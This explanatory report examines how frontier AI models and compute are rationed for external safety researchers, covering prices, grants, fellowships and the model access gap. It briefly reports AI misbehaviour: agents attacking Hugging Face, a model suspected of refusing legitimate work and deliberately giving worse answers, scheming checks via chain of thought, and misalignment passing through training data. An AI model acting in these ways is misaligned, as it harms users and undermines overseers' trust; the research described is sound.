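# Rationing frontier AI models and compute for safety research: by price or by need

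## What is scarce when a safety researcher asks for access?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them and keep the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) on their own servers. Customers use the models through a chat window or, for a fee, an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model and receive text back.

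AI safety research is the study of how frontier AI models could cause harm and how to prevent it. AI companies do some of this research themselves, and external safety researchers do the rest. These researchers work at universities, non-profits and government institutes, not for the company whose model they use, so they depend on models and compute that others own. Compute is the processing capacity that trains or runs a model, and the industry usually counts it in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour).

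Frontier AI models and compute are both scarce, so somebody has to ration them. Rationing by price gives a scarce resource to those who pay the price at which demand equals supply. Rationing by need allocates it according to a judgement of what would be lost without it. Whether either method can work depends on what is scarce, and "access" covers at least six different requests.

### What researchers ask for

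The simplest request is for chip-hours. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough chips can run these open-weight models. The usual yardstick is the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. In mid-October 2026, an index of transactions put its rent at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A server with eight H100s would therefore cost about $3,700 a week at the transaction price and $4,700 at the advertised one.

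A researcher who wants to use a company's own model buys tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The price of a token covers both the model and the chips that run it. In fine-tuning, the company also trains a copy of the model on examples the researcher supplies, for instance to test whether a little bad data makes the model behave worse in other areas.

Access to internals means reading or changing a model's weights or its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. A researcher may also want a version with fewer safeguards, because companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got round it. The last kind of access is to unreleased models, which company staff use or test before outsiders can. The difference between what staff and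 outsiders can use is called the model access gap.

### Which research needs which access

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) is the most careful attempt to match kinds of access to kinds of research, though it is now three years old. It sorts access into five groups: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and having background information such as the training data. Bucknall and Trager then coded 66 safety papers published since 2020 and interviewed 12 researchers. The table gives their count, by field, of how the papers accessed the models they studied, and the kind of access each field relied on most.

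| Research area | Papers | Built in-house | API | Open-source | Mixed | Access that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models behave as users want) | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | Fine-tuning, sets of related models, details of training |
| Evaluation (measuring capabilities and safety) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Repeated sampling, sets of related models |
| Interpretability (explaining the inner workings) | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | Reading and changing weights and activations |
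| Robustness (resistance to attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, gradients (the adjustments that training would make) |

None of the alignment or interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Evaluation research could, because it mostly consists of asking a model many questions and scoring the answers.

The "in-house" column calls for caution because Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five AI organisations and added papers that cited them, so the sample was bound to include many people with internal access. The split by employer is more informative. Of 37 papers by researchers at private firms, 26 used a model built in-house, compared with one of 18 academic papers. Ten of the academic papers used open-source models.

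A count of published papers also misses the projects that nobody started. The interviews fill some of that gap. Seven of the twelve interviewees, all mainly academics, described access as a main factor in whether a project went ahead. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, which was impossible without fine-tuning access. Another wanted to study how models keep track of variables, such as when a user tells the model to let x stand for a certain word. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models of the day struggled, so there was little point in searching those models for the mechanism.

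Lack of information has also undermined research. Bucknall and Trager cite an author who explained a model's odd behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human ratings. After publication, the author learned from several credible sources that the developer had not, which invalidated the explanation.

Parts of this account are out of date. In early 2023, interpretability researchers mostly studied toy models, and interviewees thought the field's methods were too immature and too expensive to run on the largest ones, so a lack of access to closed models was not yet holding the field back. The taxonomy also has no separate entry for versions with fewer safeguards or for unreleased models. The broad finding is more likely to last because it follows from what each kind of research does. A researcher who explains a mechanism, for example, has to be able to see it. Bucknall and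 Trager also expected evaluation, which needed little access at the time, to need more, because sampling alone may not be enough to evaluate more capable models.

### Studying a model and using one

All of this concerns models as objects of study, but researchers also use models to do research work, such as writing the code for an experiment, labelling ten thousand transcripts, or generating prompts that might make another model fail. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees describes chains of several models in which auxiliary models classify outputs or supply a reward signal. Bucknall and Trager note that using these auxiliary models does not necessarily require more than basic sampling.

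Someone who studies a model needs that particular model, often including its internals, and needs it to stay the same. Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies keep old versions available so that others can reproduce results. Someone who uses a model as labour needs a large volume of output, but can usually switch to a rival product, welcomes better versions, and has no use for the weights.

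Free tokens may be very useful to a team that automates its experiments but almost useless to an interpretability researcher whose project requires activations. The reverse mistake is worse, because a company that opens its model's internals to someone who only wanted transcripts labelled has taken a security risk for no scientific benefit.

Studying a model and using it for labour can make similar demands. Evaluation is a form of study, but it can use as many tokens as labour does, because a result needs many repetitions to be statistically sound. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that API costs were a barrier for this reason, unless OpenAI had donated credits. And where only the best model can do a piece of work, the person who uses it depends on one supplier as much as the person who studies it.

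### Short of chips, or short of permission

Two kinds of scarcity can keep a safety researcher from getting access. Capacity scarcity arises because the chip-hours or tokens one user consumes cannot serve another user at the same time. Scarcity by decision arises when a company or government limits who may use a model, whatever they would pay.

Higher prices can resolve a shortage of chips. As rents rise, some customers use fewer chips or drop out until demand matches supply, and suppliers have more reason to build more. But if a company has decided not to let outsiders read its model's weights, neither a higher offer nor a new data centre will give researchers that access.

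Bucknall and Trager give two reasons for such limits, preventing the misuse of dangerous capabilities and protecting trade secrets, and neither has much to do with capacity. They point out that even ordinary outputs can leak something, because a competitor can train a cheaper model to imitate them. One way to tell the two kinds of scarcity apart is to ask whether the researcher would get access if half the company's servers were idle. If the answer would still be no, the obstacle is the company's decision rather than its capacity. Many requests involve both. Fine-tuning, for example, uses chips and can also remove safeguards, so a company may need both spare capacity and a willingness to trust the applicant.

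Four terms from economics help in describing what a price does with scarce capacity. The research examples are illustrations.

- Willingness to pay is the most that someone would give up for a resource, which depends on their means as well as on its value to them. A doctoral student who would spend her entire $2,000 grant on testing a model's safeguards has a willingness to pay of $2,000, however important the flaw she might find.
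- Ability to pay is the part that depends on means. An advertising firm can outbid her for the same chips with money it would hardly miss.
- Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use. A company that lends a cluster to outside evaluators for a week gives up a week of serving customers or training its next model.
- An externality is a benefit or harm to people who are not party to a transaction. If the student's test leads the company to fix the flaw, every user of the model is safer, and none of them paid for her tokens.

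Allocating compute has an opportunity cost even when no money changes hands. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, describes researchers at Google competing for the company's own chips. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory DeepMind until August, was frustrated at how little compute went to long-term research, according to people familiar with the matter. Outsiders who ask such a company for free compute are competing with its own senior scientists, who already want more than they get.

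### How short is computing time?

For most of 2026, graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, were scarce. In the spring, the research firm SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100-generation GPUs and found that half the providers it asked had sold out, as it reported in *The Great GPU Shortage*. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

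By October the hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year, according to a SemiAnalysis figure reported by Hindustan Times, so a fixed budget bought about 38% fewer chip-hours than a year earlier. Cloud providers that once rented out clusters without a long commitment also now wanted multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30% paid upfront, and sometimes a guarantor. These terms could be a bigger obstacle than the rent for a university group on an annual grant.

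Over 2026, two indexes of token prices fell while an index of H100 rents rose, the Greek financial outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported on 30 November, citing an analysis by the news site Axios. It attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher who bought tokens for labour therefore probably saw costs fall while a colleague who rented chips to study an open model saw them rise.

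Signs of surplus had appeared as early as July, when Meta was planning to sell spare computing capacity to its competitors, according to Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026). More appeared in late November. SpaceX, which rents out chips on a large scale, cut its short-term rates for small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis note cited in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). On 30 November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relayed further figures from that report. One executive said multiyear rents for some advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40% within weeks, and at a trading event for chip contracts 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. On 3 December The Information's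 *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers were describing AI start-ups with more servers than they needed.

The size of the fall is in dispute. The 30 to 40% figure comes from a single unnamed executive. The price tracker Ornn recorded an 8.8% drop in on-demand rents for one Blackwell chip between 8 and 24 November, and SemiAnalysis saw a slight recovery after a similar fall. CafeF also quotes New Street Research, an analyst firm, which thought SpaceX was merely bringing small customers' rates closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid.

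The newest account, *周末鬼故事多一則？*, published by 聯合新聞網 on 4 December, draws on the technology site TechCrunch. It reports that three index providers, SemiAnalysis, Ornn and Silicon Data, all describe chip rents as fairly stable, which would mean that the wrong firms hold the chips rather than that demand has collapsed. However, those indexes mostly cover specialist rental companies and leave out much of what the largest cloud providers do.

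GPU rents have dipped over the past few weeks, but on 1 December Mint, an Indian business newspaper, still put them 20 to 70% above their level a year earlier. Even so, the drop is a reason not to treat the chip shortage as permanent. It looks more like a cycle, in which firms over-ordered because they feared running short and some are now unloading the excess. A rule for sharing out chip-hours that made sense in April 2026 may be largely unnecessary by the following April, but lower rents don't remove a company's refusal to open its model's internals.

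The easing is also uneven. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and has capacity to sell, said rents were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some large, tightly connected clusters. If he is right, prices are falling for the smaller deployments that safety researchers rent. Renting 64 H100s for thirty days would cost about $126,000 at October's transaction price, if a supplier will sign a contract that short.

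## How do researchers get credits and computing time today?

By default, researchers pay for models and computing time. Anyone in a supported country can open an account with OpenAI or Anthropic and buy tokens, and anyone who can meet a supplier's terms can rent chips. The schemes described here give selected researchers some of this access for free. Some provide API credits, which are prepaid or donated money that the holder can spend only on one company's models. In *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), Anthropic tells researchers who cannot wait for its decision that they can buy credits in the meantime.

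Anthropic and OpenAI each give researchers small grants of credits and run a fellowship. The *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes OpenAI's grants. Anthropic has taken on fellows since early 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April. In August, Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, offered larger grants in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, lets researchers use its chips, and the American and British governments run larger pools of computing time.

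Two other schemes promise scientists in general access to frontier models. One is OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The other is a Google offer, reported in Tech.eu's *Google to provide 200 European scientists access to its frontier models* (2026).

| Scheme | Who may apply | What recipients get | Basis for selection | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at universities, research organisations and non-profits | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year | Relevance and legitimacy, with particular interest in people of limited means | Unreleased models; exemption from usage policies |
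| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers on safety topics that Anthropic considers high priority | $1,000 in API credits, rarely more | Anthropic's discretion, once a month | Non-public models; fine-tuning; exemption from the usage policy |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Outside researchers, engineers and practitioners | Stipend, mentoring, compute and API credits for about five months | Research ability, technical judgement and execution | Access to internal systems |
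| Anthropic Fellows | Engineers and researchers, with no PhD or papers required | Stipend, mentoring and about $15,000 a month for compute, for four months | Ability to carry out research | Topics outside Anthropic's research priorities |
| Thinking Machines Lab Tinker grants | People with a safety project on open-weight models | Up to $50,000 in Tinker credits | The project | Closed models |
| CAIS cluster (rules of late 2025) | Researchers in machine-learning safety | Chip time with no fixed cap, subject to a queue | Strength of the proposal and past output | Work that improves general capabilities |
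| National AI Research Resource pilot (US) | US-based researchers and educators | Time on public and donated computers | Review of project proposals | Researchers based abroad |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | Mainly UK researchers, through separate calls | Time on national supercomputers | Rules of each call | Companies' closed models |
| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project (terms of July 2025) | Alignment researchers in the UK and abroad | Grants of up to £1 million, with cloud computing for some projects | Expert review | Research outside alignment and control |
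| OpenAI ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Published faculty and postdocs in science, mathematics and engineering | Three ChatGPT Plus seats for up to a year | Eligibility, then order of application | API credits |
| Google's European offer, as Tech.eu describes it | Up to 200 European scientists | Specialised science models and a share of $3 million in cloud credits | Accounts differ | Any specific provision for safety research |

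### What $1,000 buys

OpenAI's grant is slow to arrive for its size. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and allows four to six weeks after a review for the credits to arrive. Someone who applies in early January may wait until May. The credits expire after a year, and OpenAI will not transfer them, so a researcher who moves to another university has to apply again. The credits do not raise the account's rate limits, which cap how much it can send to a model in a given time, so a researcher with credits left may still have to ask permission to use them faster.

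Anthropic decides more often, on the first Monday of each month. It says it cannot reply to applicants it turns down, or give reasons, because it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. A researcher who has heard nothing after the monthly review can assume the answer was no.

How far $1,000 goes depends on the evaluation. A researcher running a 500-question test might ask each question ten times, because a model's answers vary, for a total of 5,000 requests. If each request contains 1,000 tokens and the model writes 2,000 in reply, including any reasoning the company bills as output, one run uses 5 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens.

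OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the run costs $106.25 ($6.25 for input and $100 for output), so the grant covers nine runs, enough to test one model under nine different sets of instructions. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's flagship. The grant would cover four runs on a model that costs twice as much, or two on one that costs four times as much.

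Agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools as they go) use up a grant much faster because they reread their earlier work at each step. An attempt that reads a million tokens and writes 50,000 would cost $1.75 at GPT-5's launch prices. Five attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost $875, before any discount for text the model has already processed. The grant would pay for one such run, but not for a repeat after fixing a bug.

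So $1,000 in credits can support a student paper or a pilot study that helps win a larger grant. It is poorly suited to sustained evaluation of agents and useless for research that needs a closed model's activations. The same sum in cash would rent an H100 for about fifteen days at October's transaction price, but researchers can't spend either company's credits on GPU rental.

Researchers who receive credits from OpenAI or Anthropic must still follow the company's ordinary usage policies, so those who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model in order to study it risk losing their accounts. Researchers who believe OpenAI has suspended them by mistake can appeal. Anthropic will consider an exemption for people who already collaborate closely with one of its employees, and it directs specialists in jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) to its bug bounty programme, which pays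 for such discoveries.

### Fellowships and larger grants

Researchers get the most money through fellowships. An Anthropic fellow receives about $15,000 a month for compute, or some $60,000 over four months, which is sixty times the company's usual credit grant. At October's transaction price for H100s, $15,000 a month would pay for seven of the chips running around the clock. Fellows also receive a stipend, which Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* put at a little over $65,000 for the four months.

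Fellows give up some choice of subject. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and the fellows choose among them and shape the project with the mentor. The work has to fit the company's research priorities, but the results can still be useful to everyone. In one project, fellows trained a model on number sequences written by another model that had a preference for owls. The trained model picked up the preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, and filtering the data did not stop it. Anthropic's small grants don't cover an experiment like this because it requires training models as well as prompting them.

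Anthropic reports more than 200 fellows so far. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined Anthropic full-time. The programme therefore recruits staff as well as supporting outside research, and a good share of the external researchers who get the most compute soon become Anthropic employees.

OpenAI's first Safety Fellowship began on 14 September 2026 and ends on 5 February 2027. Applications closed on 3 May, and OpenAI promised decisions by 25 July. A researcher who noticed a worrying behaviour in a model released in June would have had to wait for another round, and there may not be one, because OpenAI calls the programme a pilot. Fellows get OpenAI mentors and a bigger budget than a paying customer, but they have no access to the company's internal systems, so they study much the same models as customers do.

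Thinking Machines Lab's grants pay for fine-tuning, and the company suggests projects that mainly rely on it, such as work on safeguards that survive later training meant to remove them, or on when training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general. The company says it left the list incomplete on purpose. It had recently released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, so it has a commercial interest in evidence on how to publish weights safely. That interest doesn't make the research less valuable, but it helps explain why the grants don't cover projects on closed models.

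Google's October offer is a poor match for safety research because its "frontier models" are scientific tools. They include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. The closest to a general-purpose model is AlphaEvolve, an agent built on Google's Gemini models that searches for new algorithms. Split equally, the $3 million would come to about $15,000 per scientist, according to Qubit's *A Google európai kutatóknak is elérhetővé teszi a legfejlettebb tudományos AI-modelljeit* (2026).

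Google's offer of credits runs through RAISE, a European Commission programme that helps scientists use AI. Qubit reported on the day of the announcement that Google had not explained how it would choose recipients or divide the credits, but The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* reported that the Commission would choose recipients independently. Who chooses matters because a company can favour researchers whose work makes its products look good, and a public body has less reason to.

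In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for mentoring and funding for outside safety researchers at seven companies and found none at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. But it also recorded that Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu had published the weights of their frontier models. An interpretability researcher may find those weights more useful than $1,000 of credits, if somebody else pays for the chips to run them.

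### Shared clusters and public pools

The CAIS cluster supplies chips. Under its rules of late 2025, a researcher submits a project on machine-learning safety for approval. Once approved, the researcher may add up to four collaborators, and the group can use as many chips for as many hours as it likes. CAIS does not support work that improves a model's general capabilities, even if those improvements would lead to greater safety. It asks for a progress report three times a year, after the deadlines of the main conferences, and researchers who want more time must apply for an extension.

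The chips are free to use and have no quota, so researchers queue for them. A program called SLURM orders the jobs and gives lower priority to those that need many chips at once. No job may run for longer than 48 hours without special permission. CAIS warns that it may be difficult or impossible to reserve chips in the weeks before a conference deadline, when demand is high. The system is largely automatic, but CAIS staff can move a job up the queue case by case.

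The American pool is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the US National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. It combines time on government supercomputers with computing and model access donated by companies. Researchers and educators based in the United States submit proposals, and reviewers consider each project's merit and whether it suits the machine requested. The first call gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but the pool serves AI research of every kind, so safety projects compete with work on medicine or the climate.

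Britain's AI Research Resource is built around two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI alone has 5,448 Nvidia chips. When the government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised the institute priority on the new machines. Public computing pools rarely give safety work priority by rule. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. This £15 million fund offers grants of up to £1 million, along with computing time through a partnership with Amazon's cloud business. The grants are large enough to cover salaries too, which research groups need even when their computing time is free.

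Public supercomputers can run open-weight models and train new ones, but a government has to buy or negotiate access to any closed model it wants its researchers to study, no matter how many chips it owns.

### From a lottery to a queue

ChatGPT for Academic Researchers has the most participants of these schemes, and OpenAI has already changed how it chooses them. It is a general science programme whose stated aims do not include safety research. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers* notes that it does not include API credits.

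OpenAI launched a programme on 29 July 2026 that promised 100,000 researchers free ChatGPT access through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Each successful applicant could invite four collaborators from the same institution. They would all get the rough equivalent of ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month, for a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026).

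Demand exceeded the first cohort's capacity within two weeks. In a 10 August update to *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), OpenAI reported more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 seats. It said it would fill the first 10,000 seats by a lottery among eligible applicants and place new applicants on a waitlist. If every application were eligible and every team filled its five seats, the 10,000 seats would serve 2,000 teams, giving each application about a 15% chance.

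According to a University of Oklahoma (2026) letter to staff, applicants needed a verified university affiliation, a short description of their intended use, and a paper posted on a preprint server in the past three years that listed them as an author. Students could join only if an eligible researcher invited them.

OpenAI changed the rule again on 16 November. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, it raised its goal to 200,000 researchers and announced 50,000 new grants, which it would award to eligible researchers first come, first served from 23 November. It would email instructions to qualified researchers already on the waitlist before applications opened. By then, NDTV's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus To Indian Researchers For 1 Year* reports, about 20,000 researchers from 33 countries had joined.

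Each grant also shrank as OpenAI extended the programme to many more teams. A team now gets three seats on the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan, down from five at roughly Pro level. The July package would have cost a team about $12,000 for the year at list price. The November package is worth about $720, based on the long-standing US price of $20 a month per Plus seat. Each package costs OpenAI less than its list price to provide.

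The lottery treated applications the same whether they were sent on the first day or just before the cutoff. First come, first served favours people who hear the news early and can apply at once. NDTV describes the Indian programme as part of the same 50,000 grants, but applications from India opened on 30 November, a week after the rest. If all the grants come from a single pool, that delay may have put Indian teams at a disadvantage.

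OpenAI does not rank the proposals. It wrote at the launch that its strategy is "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention". It therefore does not have to judge whether a fusion project matters more than a proof in geometry, but a project to find a dangerous flaw in a widely used model also gets no priority over a project to speed up the writing of grant applications.

Some safety researchers can still benefit. Computer science is an eligible field, so an academic who works on robustness might use the seats to write code, review papers or analyse results. The seats are much less suitable than API credits for an evaluation that has to send thousands of identical requests from a program and record every answer. Researchers at independent safety non-profits cannot apply, because applicants must be faculty or postdocs at an academic institution.

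### Need, merit and eligibility

These bodies' published rules show whether need, merit or eligibility matters most in deciding who gets access, though none of the bodies organizes its scheme under those headings.

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program comes closest to testing need. OpenAI checks that a proposal fits the programme's aims and says it is "especially interested in subsidizing work by researchers with limited financial and institutional resources". This tests the applicant's means rather than what would be lost if the research did not happen, so a modest project by a poor researcher could pass more easily than an important one at a rich university. OpenAI publishes no threshold or weighting for this interest, so an applicant cannot tell how much a lack of money helps.

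Anthropic restricts its credit grants to topics it considers high priority. This is a rough judgement about which research would be missed most, made for whole fields at a time. The company also keeps an email address for urgent cases, and gives the example of a researcher who runs out of credits just before a major conference. Missing a deadline is a real loss to the researcher, but it is a different kind of problem from a flaw that people may already be exploiting.

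Fellowships are awarded on merit. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they care more about research ability than credentials, which helps applicants without a doctorate but still favours those who can prove their skill. CAIS considers the strength of a proposal and, when researchers apply to extend a project or start another, what they have already produced on the cluster. NAIRR and the Alignment Project also rely on reviewers' judgement of the work. These assessments can include a project's importance, but they tend to combine it with the applicant's chances of success, so a beginner's proposal on a vital question may lose to an established team's proposal that is more likely to succeed.

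Anthropic's AI for Science Program, which is not a safety programme, has the purest merit test. Under its rules, Anthropic gives credits to the highest-scoring eligible applications, after checking that the research does not raise biosecurity concerns. The credits are free, but recipients must let Anthropic train models on the data their use of them generates. OpenAI does not by default train on what academics share through its ChatGPT programme, though it may study how they use the product.

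OpenAI checks little beyond eligibility for ChatGPT for Academic Researchers. It warns that meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval, but it has chosen among eligible applicants first at random and later by how quickly they applied. Google's offer can't be classified until someone publishes the selection rules. Thinking Machines specifies the research topic in its call but doesn't explain how it would rank two good projects.

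### Allocation inside the companies

Researchers at an AI company get computing time from its managers rather than by applying for credits. The managers divide the company's chips among products, training runs and research teams, and a team that wants more has to persuade them. Teams do not bid for chips with their own money, so when Noam Shazeer's team at Google lost chips to another project, his only options were to argue against the decision or leave.

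Safety teams can, in principle, do better when managers allocate chips than when teams bid for them. A team that finds flaws brings in no revenue, so it would do badly in an auction against the team that runs the company's main product. Managers can give it chips anyway if they think its work matters. But they can also take the chips back because the work brings in no revenue, and the team has no contract to prevent this.

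The best-known case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company created in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over the following four years. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Later that month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20%.

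Leike had direct knowledge, but he had just left in open disagreement with OpenAI's leadership. Fortune's sources were unnamed. Together, their accounts are good evidence that the team was short of compute, and weaker evidence of how much it received. The wording of the promise makes it harder to say firmly whether OpenAI kept it. The promise covered a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total. It also did not say how much the team would get in each of the four years, so OpenAI could have supplied very little in the first year and still claimed that the rest would follow.

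Leike moved to Anthropic, and his endorsement now appears at the top of the page where Anthropic recruits its fellows. That page lists a monthly dollar amount, so fellows can check whether they receive it. OpenAI, by contrast, had promised the Superalignment team a percentage of an unpublished total and set no delivery dates.

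## Which models can money not buy, and who gets them?

Researchers who win credits or fellowships mostly work with models that anyone can buy. More money gets them more tokens, but not the models that AI companies keep off the market, including some of their most capable ones. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it still needs permission from Anthropic or OpenAI to examine their unreleased models.

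### Five causes of the model access gap

By mid-2026 safety researchers were discussing five causes of the model access gap. In rough order of seriousness, these were non-release, deployment lag, safeguards, costs and rate limits, and elicitation. The order was a judgement, since nobody had measured the effects.

Non-release means that a company builds a model and never sells it. In late June, the companies' strongest models were not for sale at any price, and hardly any external safety researchers could use them. Governments may discourage releases because they see the best models as a security risk or a national advantage. Companies may also be able to keep earning money from older models, or from cheap ones that imitate the private model, while keeping the largest in-house.

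New models are still going on general sale, though some researchers thought it plausible that the mid-2026 generation would be the last. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that on 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Deployment lag is the time between a model's first use inside the company and its release. The same lag puts outsiders further behind when models are improving faster. Suppose AI multiplies the speed of research by some number, and this number doubles at a steady rate. Outsiders who wait three months have about 84% of the insiders' speed-up if the number doubles every year, but only an eighth if it doubles every month.

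One set of guesses about this gap in software research comes from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. In June 2028, insiders would work 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and outsiders three months behind perhaps twice as fast. The speed-ups would reach 84 times for insiders and 9 times for outsiders by February 2029, and 1,700 and 84 times by May. With a six-month lag, the outsiders' speed-up that May would be only 9 times. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how AI will speed up its own development, and nobody has observed speed-ups this large. They probably also overstate the gap for safety work, much of which involves policy or conceptual questions where AI helps less than with software.

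Safeguards widen the gap because companies add them to public models, while their staff can probably use versions without them. In June Anthropic announced two related models, Mythos 5 for a restricted group and Fable 5 for the public, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Researchers disagree about how much safeguards matter. Some said cybersecurity safeguards had become a serious obstacle to their work on controlling untrustworthy models. A strategy researcher said Fable fairly often blocked work with no apparent connection to hacking. One user got refusals while working on an unusual model design and stopped using Fable for that work, partly because they feared it was also giving deliberately worse answers. But another ran about two million tokens of interpretability work on small models through Fable without trouble.

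These are a few volunteered accounts, so they can't show how often Fable refuses legitimate requests. The filters may also react to something earlier in a conversation, which would help explain why similar requests had different results.

Money helps most when a model is on sale but costs and rate limits keep outsiders from running it as heavily as the developer's staff do. Philanthropists might cover very large bills if companies agreed to sell outsiders their best internal models without a markup.

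Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by fine-tuning it or building tools around it. The company's staff may have techniques that outsiders lack. This gap probably matters little to outsiders who use the model as labour, because the company will already have tuned it for research tasks and they should get much of the benefit. It matters more to those who study the model, since fine-tuning may be the experiment itself.

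### Critical software and vetted users

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic supplies a model that it will not sell to the public. In spring 2026 it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. On 2 June it said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. A week later it announced that Mythos 5 would also go first to Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government.

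Anthropic was therefore choosing partners by need, judged by what the world would lose if a partner went without, and not by which organisations had the least money or the best security. Some outside safety groups had expected security to be the main obstacle and had considered paying for professional certification, but a certificate would not have got them into Glasswing.

The need Anthropic recognised was to defend software. A team studying whether Mythos deceives its users has no critical code to protect, and Glasswing's partners appear to be mostly technology and infrastructure organisations. Firms whose software reaches 100 million people are also likely to be valuable customers, so it is hard to tell how far need explains the choice of partners.

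Trusted-access schemes give vetted users a model that is already on sale, with some of its safeguards relaxed. OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program. Companies also vet life-science researchers. A question about exploiting a security flaw could come from a hospital's security team or a criminal gang, and a question about a virus could come from a vaccine developer or a terrorist, so companies check who is asking.

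In mid-2026 researchers knew of no such scheme for the safeguards on AI research. These safeguards are a particular problem for anyone measuring how well a model could automate AI development, because they block the tasks in the test. OpenAI let METR use GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails before the model's release in June, but that was an arrangement with one established evaluator. University groups had no form for requesting the same access.

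### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators tested unreleased models long before 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that these evaluators normally get models the company intends to release. When an evaluation requires it, OpenAI may also supply a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. OpenAI let several organisations read GPT-5's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) to look for signs that the model was scheming or hiding its abilities.

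Demands for deeper access grew after July 2026, when autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, went to OpenAI to investigate. They planned for two days but needed six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They would have reached their conclusions without it if they had kept to the original schedule.

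In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised them "employee-like access".

Anthropic's programme came first. On 15 October Reuters reported that six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

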